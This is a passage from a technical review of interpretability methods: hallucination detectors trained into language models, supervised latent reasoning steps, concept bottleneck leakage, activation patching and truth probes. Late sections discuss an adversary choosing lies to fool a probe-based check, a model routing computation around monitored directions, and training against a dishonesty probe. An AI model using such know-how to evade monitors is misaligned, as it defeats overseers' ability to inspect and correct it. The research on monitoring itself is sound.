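| Detection alone, middle layer | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Detection alone, final layer | 0.937 | 0.835 |

Keeping the language task lowers the AUC by 0.004 in Qwen3-4B and by 0.032 in Gemma-3-270M, which is about a fifteenth the size. A smaller network may have less room for both tasks, but two models are too few to establish a trend (a later section compares more base models). In Llama-3.1-8B, the KL penalty with λ = 0.5 also lowered the AUC by 0.004 compared with unregularised adapters.

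We know less here about how training the detector affects the model's performance on the language task. The share of well-formed responses from Llama-2-7B fell from 99.93% to 98.41%, and the share of relevant ones from 98.59% to 98.03%, both measured on RAGognizer's own test set. Ridder and colleagues did not vary λ or test the models on tasks unrelated to hallucination, so they could have missed the kind of damage found with MMLU in the unregularised Llama adapters.

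### Trained heads, fresh probes and linearity

Obeso and colleagues report scores from the trained head, not a fresh probe. This matters little for judging linear decodability, because the head is linear and they scored it on held-out responses with outside labels. However, an entity's score is the maximum over its tokens, so it combines linear readings from several activations rather than one.

A high score from RAGognizer's head would not show that the content is linearly decodable, because that head is nonlinear. Ridder and colleagues measured the rise from 0.789 to 0.896 separately, and they do not name the classifier they used. The original model had no trained head, so they must have fitted a classifier to it afterwards. In a related analysis of the frozen Llama-2-7B, they fitted a linear probe (logistic regression) at every layer.

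If they did the same for the jointly trained model, the rise is the kind of evidence from a fresh probe that a claim of linear decodability needs. If the 0.896 comes from the trained nonlinear head, some of the rise may be due to that head's greater decoding power. In Dingeto's experiment with a nonlinear head on Pythia-160M, the words became linearly decodable anyway, which makes real linear gains more likely here but doesn't prove them.

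### Two meanings of fabrication

The detector of Obeso and colleagues learned to mark details that a web search fails to support, while RAGognizer learned to mark details that the given passages fail to support. Ridder and colleagues compared RAGognizer on Qwen3-4B with the other detector on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a KL penalty of 0.05. When a passage contradicted what a model would have learned in training, RAGognizer had the higher AUC, at 0.938 against 0.851. Without a passage, the detector of Obeso and colleagues was slightly ahead, at 0.723 against 0.693.

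On three question-answering benchmarks, RAGognizer's average token-level AUC was 15 points higher than the other detector's (0.869 against 0.722). The other detector's loss probably exaggerates this gap. It ends with ω = 1, which trains the head to flag one token per entity, but token-level scoring counts the entity's unflagged tokens as misses. The gap on the same benchmarks shrinks to 6 points when the comparison uses the highest token score in each response. One of the benchmarks is RAGognizer's own test set, and the base models also differ, so even the smaller gap is weak evidence about which training method is better.

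### When the model's behaviour changes

Both systems train on stored, labeled responses. Changing the adapters does not change whether a date in a stored response is fabricated, so the detector's loss cannot fall merely because the model has started to write more carefully. In reinforcement learning with probe scores as rewards, the model instead generates new text and learns from the scores it receives. The company Goodfire uses hallucination probes this way in *Features as Rewards* (2026). A later section discusses the risks of training against a probe.

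The texts change once people use the adapted model, but the rule for labelling them stays the same. Suppose a detector flags 70% of responses that contain hallucinations and 10% of those that don't. If 57% of responses contain hallucinations, as with the original Llama-2-7B, 90% of the flagged responses contain them. At the jointly trained model's rate of 13%, only about half of the flagged responses do, even though the AUC could be the same.

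The remaining hallucinations may also be harder to detect. If the model declines to answer whenever its activations signal missing evidence, the remaining fabrications will tend to lack a clear signal in the activations, which the detector also uses. An AUC measured on the original model's responses could therefore overstate how well the detector works on the adapted model's responses. Obeso and colleagues tested each detector on text from the original model, so their AUCs do not measure this effect. A strong KL penalty should keep the two models' text similar.

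They also noticed changes in behaviour. The adapted models seemed more cautious when regularisation was weak and the head was at the last layer. One gave the wrong name for a referee and added that it could not confirm the name. Another cited studies on collagen and then wrote in its list of references that it could not find them. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

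The researchers saw this only with the head at the last layer, where the activation h feeds directly into the output layer. That layer computes next-token scores as roughly U·h, where U is a weight matrix. If training shifts the activation of a doubtful statement by δ along the head's direction v, the scores change by roughly δ·U·v. One possible explanation is that this change happens to favour hedging words. RAGognizer's head is at the middle layer, yet the model's behaviour changed much more, which is another reason to suspect that the language-modelling term contributed to the drop in hallucinations.

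In one experiment, Obeso and colleagues used the detector while the model was writing. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, adapted with a KL penalty of 0.5, short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Whenever the detector scored a token above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention. Accuracy on the attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and right answers from about 212 to 96. The detector removed 83% of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers, a loss that Obeso and colleagues consider too high for practical use.

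## Hidden reasoning steps trained to be readable as text

Labeling data for a hallucination detector takes a lot of work because someone has to check every response. When a model learns to solve problems in steps, the training data can already supply the labels, since worked solutions contain the steps. Researchers have used these labels to make reasoning readable in models that no longer write it down.

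### Reasoning without words

A language model usually does better on an arithmetic word problem if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This is slow because the model runs once for every token it writes. In latent reasoning, the model carries the intermediate steps as vectors instead. Coconut, an early method by Hao and colleagues, feeds the last layer's activation back in as the next input, in place of a token's vector. After a few such vectors, the model writes only the answer, so a person has no steps to read.

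Coconut's training loss covers only the answer, which can cause training to fail. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) increased the number of latent vectors in a Coconut model. Accuracy generally improved up to four vectors, then collapsed to 12.5% at five. The vectors in the collapsed model had become nearly identical. They decoded mostly into number tokens, and operators such as + and − had almost disappeared.

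### How LOTUS matches positions to steps

In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) train each latent position to predict its own token. Their method, LOTUS, places six blocks of 25 latent positions between the question and the answer. Position j in block i predicts token j of step i in the written solution.

One test question is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses 3 and another 4, then sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. The first block is therefore responsible for the subtraction tokens and the second for the multiplication tokens.

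The model processes a question as follows:

1. It reads the question once and stores the intermediate results.
2. It runs all 150 latent positions through its layers in parallel, starting from learned vectors E.
3. It adds the resulting activations to E and runs the same layers again, so that h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾). It repeats this loop six times.
4. It keeps the final activations in place and writes the answer.

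During training, the model's own output head (its output layer) also reads each final activation. The loss is

L = L_ans + 0.05 · L_step

L_ans is the ordinary loss on the answer. L_step is the average of −log p(T_ij) over the tokens of the written steps, where p(T_ij) is the probability that the output head assigns to T_ij, the correct token at position j of block i. When a step is shorter than its block, the leftover positions have no target.

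Training starts with a model that already writes out its steps, then converts one more step into a block each epoch. About 99% of the training solutions fit into six steps. The model can answer without decoding the blocks, and the loop takes 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written steps.

### The output head as a linear reader

An output head first normalises the activation and then applies a linear map. In Llama models, which Fan and colleagues used for their main results, the score of token v is

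score_v = u_v · h / r(h)

Here r(h) is the root mean square of the numbers in h, and u_v is a fixed vector of weights for the token, which includes the normalisation's learned weights. Dividing by r(h) scales all the scores by the same positive factor, so the highest-scoring token stays the same. The head's top token is therefore the output of a linear classifier with one class for each of about 128,000 tokens.

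This makes LOTUS closely similar to RECAP, with two differences. Its reader is a permanent part of the model, so an auditor doesn't need a separate probe. The same weights also have to produce the answer, which constrains the directions that can encode the steps more than a separate head would.

Fan and colleagues did not fit new probes. This is a minor gap for LOTUS, because the output head is linear and they scored it on 1,319 held-out questions. The head's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what the best linear probe could achieve. This also holds for the models they compare LOTUS with, but the gap matters more there, because a model that never learned to express its steps in the output head's directions may still encode them in other directions, which a new probe would find.

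### Accuracy and readability

The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The last column is the share of tokens in the reference steps that an output head ranked first when applied directly to the final latent activations.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Step tokens read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 71.5 | – |
| Answers without steps | 38.3 | – |
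| CODI | 60.8 | – |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 62.3 | – |
| LOTUS, answer loss only | 63.3 | 9.4 |
| LOTUS with auxiliary decoder | 69.9 | 12.4 |
| LOTUS | 70.0 | 70.9 |

Supervising the steps raised accuracy by 6.7 points over the same looped network trained with only the answer loss. In Pythia-160M, readability had no clear benefit and sometimes substantially reduced performance. This is probably because the model needs the intermediate results of a calculation to find the answer, whereas a list of recent words helps little with next-token prediction.

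In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain does not depend on whether the output head can read the steps. One variant uses an auxiliary decoder, a second language model that reads the latent blocks during training and predicts the written steps. This variant is practically as accurate as the one with direct supervision, though its own output head recovers only 12.4% of the step tokens from the final activations. In GPT-2, which is much smaller, direct supervision did better, with 44.1% correct compared with 35.5% for the auxiliary decoder.

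The 70.9% overstates how much of the reasoning an auditor could recover. Every step in the training data has the same brackets and an equals sign, and some of these tokens are easy to predict from position alone. The rate for numbers would be more informative. Fan and colleagues measured numbers separately, but on questions from the training set, and they scored each number at whichever latent position gave it the highest probability. Numbers from the reference solution had an average loss of 0.07 nats per token (a probability of about 93%), compared with 8.16 nats for random numbers from other questions.

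Numbers that appear only in a different valid solution that was not in the training data fell in between, at 4.28 nats. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the latent positions represent alternative ways of solving the problem. But the model may simply give some probability to any product or sum of the numbers it has just read. A stricter control, using wrong numbers computed from the same question, would test this.

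The step loss scores each position separately, so the decoded tokens may not form a sensible step. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two first steps, 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 12 = 24. Taking the most likely token at each position could then give 3 × 12 = 6, which matches neither. The model computes its answer from the activations rather than the decoded tokens, so this doesn't harm the answer, but it could mislead someone reading the tokens.

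When Fan and colleagues trained with the step loss alone, the output head recovered only 9.1% of the step tokens, even though this loss rewards recovering them. They attribute the failure to the missing answer loss, which would otherwise make the blocks fit together. Another possible explanation is that they chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on validation questions, which is a poor guide for a model that was never trained to answer.

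### Decoders that are language models

SIM-CoT, the earlier method that inspired the auxiliary decoder, adds step supervision to existing forms of latent reasoning. The target model produces one latent vector z_k per step, and a decoder with the same architecture as the target model writes out step k from z_k. The loss is

L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_k,t | z_k, y_k,1, …, y_k,t−1)

where y_k,t is token t of step k. The error signal passes through the decoder into z_k and on into the target model. Developers discard the decoder after training, or keep it to display the steps.

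Accuracy on GSM8K rose in every model that Wei and colleagues tested. With GPT-2, Coconut improved from 36.6% to 44.8%, compared with 42.7% for written steps. CODI, which was stronger to begin with, gained only 0.6 points on GPT-2 and 3.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama it reached 64.1%, compared with 71.7% for written steps.

The decoder's success shows that z_k contains information about the step, but not that a linear probe could read it. For example, suppose the step is 12 × 3 = 36. The decoder receives z_k and the tokens it has already written, so once it has produced "12 × 3 =", it can compute 36. The latent vector only has to identify 12, 3 and the multiplication, in any form that a language model can interpret.

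Results from the LOTUS variant show how much a decoder contributes. Its auxiliary decoder recovered 64.5% of the step tokens when it continued from its own output, and 84.3% when it received the correct earlier tokens. The model's output head alone recovered 12.4%. Comparing the decoder with the output head isn't entirely fair, because the decoder learned to read block 1 after the first loop, block 2 after the second and so on, whereas the output head read all the blocks after the last loop.

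*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. The model reasons with three latent vectors, and a 0.6-billion-parameter decoder writes out the next part of the reasoning from each one. On the MMStar benchmark, the same base model writes about 142 tokens of reasoning, so each vector would replace about 47. A decoder that turns one vector into that much text could easily fill in plausible details, much as the verbalizers did.

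CoLT averaged 79.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 75.7% for written reasoning and 74.0% for SIM-CoT on the same base model. On four of them, the average fell from 74.8% to 63.6% without any supervision of the latent vectors, and was 68.0% with only the decoding loss.

A second loss seems to have helped even more, raising the average to 69.3% by itself, but its formula cannot explain the gain. The loss compares the latent vector with the decoder's activation after processing the written reasoning, and it blocks the error signal at the latent vector. As Hu and colleagues define it, the loss therefore trains only the decoder and leaves the target model unchanged. Either their code differs from the formula or the gain has another cause.

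There is limited evidence on how well the latent vectors decode. Hu and colleagues show two examples in which the decoded text follows the problem sensibly, and Wei and colleagues rely on a case study. Neither paper reports a linear probe for the steps.

### Hidden steps without step-by-step supervision

CODI shows what latent vectors can contain when no loss ties each one to a step. The same model learns a first mode, in which it writes the steps before the answer, and a second, in which it produces latent vectors instead of the steps. An added loss pulls the activations in the second mode towards those in the first, but only at the position just before the answer.

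Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent positions on a task where every intermediate value is known. In the two-step version, the model receives x₁, x₂ and x₃ and computes

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)
s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value s₂ is 55 mod 50, or 5, and the answer s₃ is 21. Liang and Pan then froze the model and fitted linear probes with one class for each of the 50 possible values. They tested the probes on held-out problems that the model had solved correctly.

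The probes read s₂ almost perfectly at all six latent positions. They could not read x₃ there, but they could read it at the marker that ends the latent positions and, with about 85% accuracy, just before the answer. The model copies x₃ directly from the question when x₃ is used, so the latent positions don't have to carry it.

Intermediate values can thus become linearly decodable without a loss on the latent vectors, which is a reason for caution about the 9.4% for LOTUS with the answer loss alone. However, CODI learns from written steps in its other mode. The pattern disappeared when Liang and Pan removed both that training and the added loss, but remained when they removed only the added loss.

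The content also depends on what the task requires. In problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were decodable, even when there were 31 steps. This is possible because many multiplications modulo 50 erase differences between earlier values. Multiplying by 10, for example, takes both 3 and 8 to 30. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values in this way, so the model can often compute the answer from the last few inputs and very little information about the earlier ones.

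When the modulus was prime, so that no multiplication merged values, the model performed much worse, and even the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded. An auditor who wants to see every step cannot count on a model to keep them all, so there is reason to supervise each one. No one seems to have tested whether LOTUS-style supervision would preserve all the steps on this task.

### Effect of the decoded steps on the answer

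Liang and Pan also tested whether the model uses s₂. They took two problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and replaced an activation from the first problem with the corresponding one from the second. This changed the answer to that of the second problem in 80.1% of cases at the first latent position and 71.5% at the second. It did so in only 0.5% of cases at the fifth position and never at the sixth, although the probes could read s₂ at all six positions.

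The later copies also carry some usable information. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to any latent position except the fifth, the model got 47% of the problems right, compared with 97% when only the second was available. When they blocked every latent position and both surrounding markers, accuracy was 3.8%. Replacing only the fifth vector has little effect because the earlier copies remain.

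There is no comparable test for LOTUS, SIM-CoT or CoLT. Fan and colleagues describe their readouts as diagnostic and note that the model can answer correctly even when the readout is garbled. In one problem with a correct total of 160, the readouts from the late blocks varied among 120, 140, 160 and 180, and the model answered 180.

They did show that the loop as a whole matters, since a single iteration instead of six lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 22.7%. Another of their tests suggests that the activations also carry information that the readout doesn't show. When they kept only the first position of each block, accuracy was still 51.4%, well above the 38.3% for a model trained without steps. The first position learns to predict the brackets that open every step, so its expected readout reveals nothing about the problem. (These are two differently trained models, so the comparison is only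 suggestive.)

Experiments on other latent reasoning models give more reason to doubt that latent steps always influence the answer. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent vectors of four image-reasoning models with uninformative ones. For every model and dataset, at least one replacement changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that models tend to settle on an answer before using all their latent steps, so a step decoded from a late position may not have influenced it.

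A sensible-looking sequence of steps may not be specific to latent reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns previously credited to feeding vectors back into the model also appear in comparable models without this feedback, and even in untrained ones. It also found that a latent vector's influence on the answer is often concentrated in a few directions, which may not be the ones a readout uses.

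A direct test for LOTUS would be to shift an activation so that the output head decodes the number of eggs left to sell as 8 instead of 9, and see whether the answer changes from 18 to 16.

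## Concept bottlenecks, and whether the model uses what can be read

Researchers can test whether a model depends on a decoded value by editing that value and checking whether the answer changes. A concept bottleneck model has this dependence by design, because it first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

### From concepts to an answer

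*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea for deep networks and tested it on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify the species of birds in photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

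To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, they resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept. The layers up to that point form a function g, which maps the input x to concept scores ĉ. The remaining layers form a function f, which maps the scores to the answer:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on the scores that g produces. Joint training fits both at once to the loss

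L = L_task + λ · L_concept

L_task is the error in the answer, L_concept is the error summed over the concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

| Training | Arthritis grade, error | Bird species, % wrong | X-ray concepts, error | Bird concepts, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
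| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 0.529 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 0.527 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.543 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3 (probe) |
| Ordinary network plus concept loss | 0.425 | 16.2 | – | – |

The x-ray errors are root mean square errors, and the arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3. The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy on x-rays. On birds, joint training is 2.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two methods are more than 6 points less accurate.

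A user of a bottleneck model can correct a concept and get a new answer. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the error in the predicted grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best, because its f, which predicts the grade from the concepts, had been trained on true concept values.

The bottleneck can also keep irrelevant information out of the answer. In another experiment, each bird species had its own type of background during training, and the researchers shuffled the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network then got the species wrong in 62.7% of images, and the joint model in 48.2%.

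### An added head leaves the model free

The last row of the table shows a network trained with an auxiliary loss that makes its last layer's activations predictive of the concepts. RECAP's heads work the same way. This network had the lowest error on birds, but it doesn't support intervening on a concept. It computes its answer from the whole activation, not from the head's prediction, so editing the prediction doesn't change the answer.

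The model may use the readable direction, or it may compute its answer from the rest of the activation. A strict bottleneck rules out the second possibility because the model must compute its answer from the concepts alone. That restriction is acceptable when ten clinical signs nearly determine the grade, but no short list of concepts is enough to predict the next word of an arbitrary text. A head that reads out concepts can be added to a language model without restricting what the model may use.

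### What a score of 0.6 can carry

A bottleneck limits how many values reach f, but each value is a real number and can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. This is called leakage.

Suppose two x-rays both show a bone spur, but one patient has severe arthritis and the other has a mild case. The true concept value is 1 for both, so it can't be used to tell the cases apart. If the model gives the severe case a spur score of 0.9 and the mild case 0.6, a radiologist reading the scores would conclude that both knees have a spur. But f can learn to treat spur scores above 0.75 as severe and lower scores as mild, which gets both cases right.

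Joint training rewards this leakage. Suppose the two kinds of x-ray are equally common and f has no other information. If both get a score of 0.9, the cross-entropy for the answer can't go below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Lowering the score for mild cases to 0.6 raises the average concept loss from 0.11 to 0.31 nats but lets the task loss fall almost to zero. With λ = 1, the total loss drops by about 0.49 nats. Scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would separate the cases just as well and add only 0.006 nats to the concept loss. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage.

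Correcting the concepts can then make the answer worse, because setting both scores to 1 removes the information f was using. Koh and colleagues saw something similar in an x-ray model trained with λ = 0.01, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training x-ray models with a single concept. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. A joint model with one concept was nearly as good as one with all ten (0.42), so it must have passed on more than the concept.

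They argue that sequential training doesn't reward g for leaking, since g is trained without the answers. But in their results, the sequential models outperform the true values for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explain how this can happen. They trained a sequential model to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image, and a model using them properly would be right 50% of the time. The trained model was right 69% of the time. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher score for "is a four" than one that looks nothing like it. The two scores therefore describe the digit's shape, and f learned to use this information.

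Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck had neurons for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. A joint model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

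### Remedies for leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues recommend independent training, which leaves the extra information in the scores but keeps f from learning to use it. The drawback, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out, is that f is trained on the true concepts but receives noisy predictions in use. This mismatch may partly explain why the independent model's error on birds is 24.0%, against 19.9% for the joint model.

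Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, but many rounded scores together can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each defined by which side of a random plane an image falls on. With 100 of these, a model could tell odd from even digits with 92% accuracy using the unrounded scores and 78% using the rounded ones.

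Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled neuron to capture whatever the named concepts miss, but it didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and the named neurons still leaked. Decorrelating the concept scores wasn't enough to prevent leakage either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For concepts that are independent, they recommend penalising the mutual information between the scores. They also suggest using leakage to detect missing concepts. If soft scores predict the answer much better than true labels do, the list probably lacks a concept, and an expert can look for it.

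*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes adding a second head. The usual head predicts the concept from its part of the activation, and the new one predicts that part of the activation from the concept. In the x-ray example, the concept is 1 for both x-rays, so the second head has to make the same prediction for both. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts 0.75, which is off by 0.15 each time, and the model can remove this error only by giving both x-rays the same score. The method needs a label for each concept but no list of what might leak.

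### Language models with a concept layer

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied bottlenecks to text. Their classifiers sort reviews and articles using 208 to 476 concepts written by ChatGPT, such as "overpriced" for a restaurant. An embedding model scores how well each concept matches each text, and the language model learns to reproduce these scores in its concept neurons. A sparse linear layer then computes the class from those neurons.

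These classifiers are about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned ones, at 94.1% compared with 94.6% on film reviews. But one step adds information about the correct class to the concept labels. Before training, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the one ChatGPT wrote the concept for. A negative review that praises the portions therefore gets a zero for "generous portion sizes". This step raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1%. Some of the gain presumably comes from leakage through the labels, with neurons learning the class along with the concept.

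For text generation, Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to Llama-3-8B, alongside an unsupervised layer for the other information needed to predict the next word. As with an added head, the model's output then need not depend on the concepts. To prevent this, they train a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the unsupervised layer, and train that layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform.

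They measured steerability by setting one concept neuron to a high value, generating text, and checking whether a separate classifier assigned the text to that concept:

| Data | Concept accuracy, with / without the extra training | Steerability, with / without | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 96.4% / 96.8% | 0.82 / 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.6% / 98.3% | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.50 |
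| News topics | 94.4% / 94.2% | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.25 |
| DBpedia categories | 99.2% / 99.3% | 0.76 / 0.21 | 0.07 |

The concepts are equally readable with or without the extra training, but their influence on the text differs greatly. On DBpedia, a neuron that identifies the category 99.3% of the time moves the text into the chosen category only 21% of the time. Measuring readability alone would miss this difference. The extra training may also leave concept information in the unsupervised layer in a nonlinear form, which the linear classifier used to look for it could miss.

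The company Guide Labs trained a language model with supervised concepts from the start, using 1.35 trillion tokens, and announced it in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*). According to its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company first built an annotator that labels passages with more than 33,000 concepts, then used it to label over a trillion tokens.

Steerling-8B has a concept module between its last layer and its output layer. The activation that reaches the output layer is a sum of three parts, so the score of each possible next token y is also a sum:

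score_y = W_y · h_known + W_y · h_unknown + W_y · h_residual

W_y holds the output layer's weights for that token. The first part is built from the supervised concepts, the second from concepts that the model discovers without labels, and the third is the remainder. Because the sum is exact, a user can see how much each concept adds to a token's score and suppress any concept by removing its term.

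The prediction also depends on the unknown and residual parts, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* goes too far in describing the module as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. The unknown part contains some recognisable concepts, including British spelling and broken Unicode (Guide Labs, *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026), but someone has to work out what they mean after training, just as with an ordinary model. Leakage is also possible despite the exact sum, which shows how much a concept's term contributed but not whether the size of that term reflects only the concept.

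The company reports that the concept module adds a small overhead that doesn't grow with scale, and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. It also reports that larger models predict the concepts more accurately and send more of each prediction through the concepts instead of the residual. These are the company's measurements of its own product. If they hold up, supervised concepts are practical at a much larger scale than the 160 million parameters at which Dingeto tested RECAP.

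### Bottlenecks fitted to a frozen backbone

Another kind of bottleneck requires less training because it leaves the trained network, or backbone, unchanged. Sun and colleagues report that several groups have built such bottlenecks for image models from concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to a network's activations much like the weights of a linear probe. The developer computes a score along each direction and trains a new answer layer on the scores.

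Such a bottleneck can't make a concept more linearly decodable than it already is in the frozen activations. In the table of Koh and colleagues' results, linear probes on the ordinary network predicted the x-ray concepts with an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for networks trained on the concepts. The probes got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the networks trained on them.

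The new answer layer depends on the concept scores, so a user can intervene on them. But its answers come from a new model. If the original network is still used with its own output layer, the bottleneck doesn't explain how that network produces its answers.

### Activation patching

For a model without a bottleneck, whether it uses some content is an experimental question. The standard experiment is activation patching:

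1. Run the model on input A and on input B, which differ in the content of interest, and save the activations.
2. Run the model on A again, but replace the activation at the tap with the one from B.
3. Let the later layers continue from there, and measure how far the output moves towards the output for B.

Liang and Pan's swap of latent vectors between arithmetic problems was an experiment of this kind. Replacing the whole activation tests everything it holds. To test only the content that a probe reads, one can replace just the component along the probe's direction v:

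h_patched = h_A + ((v·h_B − v·h_A) / ‖v‖²) · v

With v = (1, 0), h_A = (0.2, 0.7) and h_B = (1.4, −0.3), the patched activation is (1.4, 0.7). The probe now gives the reading for B, while the second coordinate still comes from A.

A large effect shows that the later layers respond to what changed. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold other copies of the content, as Liang and Pan's model did. Guide Labs also warns that patching two directions at once may not produce the sum of their separate effects.

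Dingeto reports that patching the tap in RECAP's case changes behaviour by only about 0.003, and calls the designated content "behaviorally inert". This is weak evidence, because the figure appears only in a remark about the paper's limitations, without a unit, a procedure or a comparison with the control model. Still, a small effect is what one would expect, since the heads' loss rewards the model for storing the words at the tap and nothing rewards the later layers for reading them there. In Pythia-160M, those layers can also attend to the earlier position where a word occurred. So the model may still use the word, and the result shows only that it makes little use of this copy. That would also explain why ordinary fine-tuning erases the copy so quickly.

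### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUC of 0.98. They told the model to answer incorrectly and had it judge factual statements as "True" or "False". Then they removed parts of its activation at layer 20 and counted how many answers flipped.

To choose the parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of directions d_i from a large learned dictionary, most of them with a strength f_i of zero. The probe's total then splits up in the same way:

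w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

One ranking ordered the 16,384 features by |w·d_i|, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. A second ranking used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100.

| Removed from the activation | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
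|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's total | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe changed its reading about three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Using 54 features high in both rankings flipped 27% of answers, while using 54 that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%.

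Despite the paper's title, this probe does read something the model uses, since removing its direction flips far more answers than removing random features. Inferring the causes of behaviour from the probe's weights fails because the alignment score ignores how strongly a feature is active, and a feature that is never active can't affect anything. The 16 features in the second row of the table were selected partly for their activity, and they reproduced nearly the whole effect.

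The direction also does not turn honesty on or off. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The main results come from one model, one layer and one task. On a held-out split, the gap between the shared features and the probe-only ones was smaller, at 12.2% versus 8.5%.

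### What an overseer can do with unused content

Content that the model stores but doesn't use can still serve as evidence about the input, and Dingeto's check of a verbalizer's claims relies on this. In a harder version of the check, an adversary takes an honest explanation and replaces a true word with whichever absent word lowers the reconstruction score least. This cuts the penalty for lying from 0.173 to 0.022. A probe on the RECAP model still ranked true words above the lies with an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.508 on the control. Even when the adversary knew the probe and chose lies to fool it, the AUC on the RECAP model was 0.909.

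None of this requires the model to act on the words. The activation exists before the explanation does, and an adversary who can only edit text can't change it. Flags from hallucination detectors are likewise useful if they match the facts, whether or not the language model uses the signal, because a separate program can stop the answer or warn the reader.

Content the model doesn't use can also show what information was available to it. If a probe finds that a warning in a document reached the tap, a developer investigating a bad answer can rule out that the warning was lost before that point, though the model may not have used it.

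To explain a model's answer, change it by editing an activation, or monitor a plan, an overseer needs content that the model uses. If the model doesn't use the readable copy of a plan to carry it out, the copy may look harmless while the model does something else. Dingeto warns that a model could route its computation around the monitored directions. For these purposes, a developer should repeat the patching test after each round of training, because a newly trained probe could be accurate without revealing such a change.

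## Fine-tuning that penalises what a probe detects

A developer can also use a probe to change what a model does. If the probe detects dishonesty in the activations, the developer can add its score to the loss and train the model until the score falls. As in training with a head, an error signal passes through a small reader into the model, but the incentive is different.

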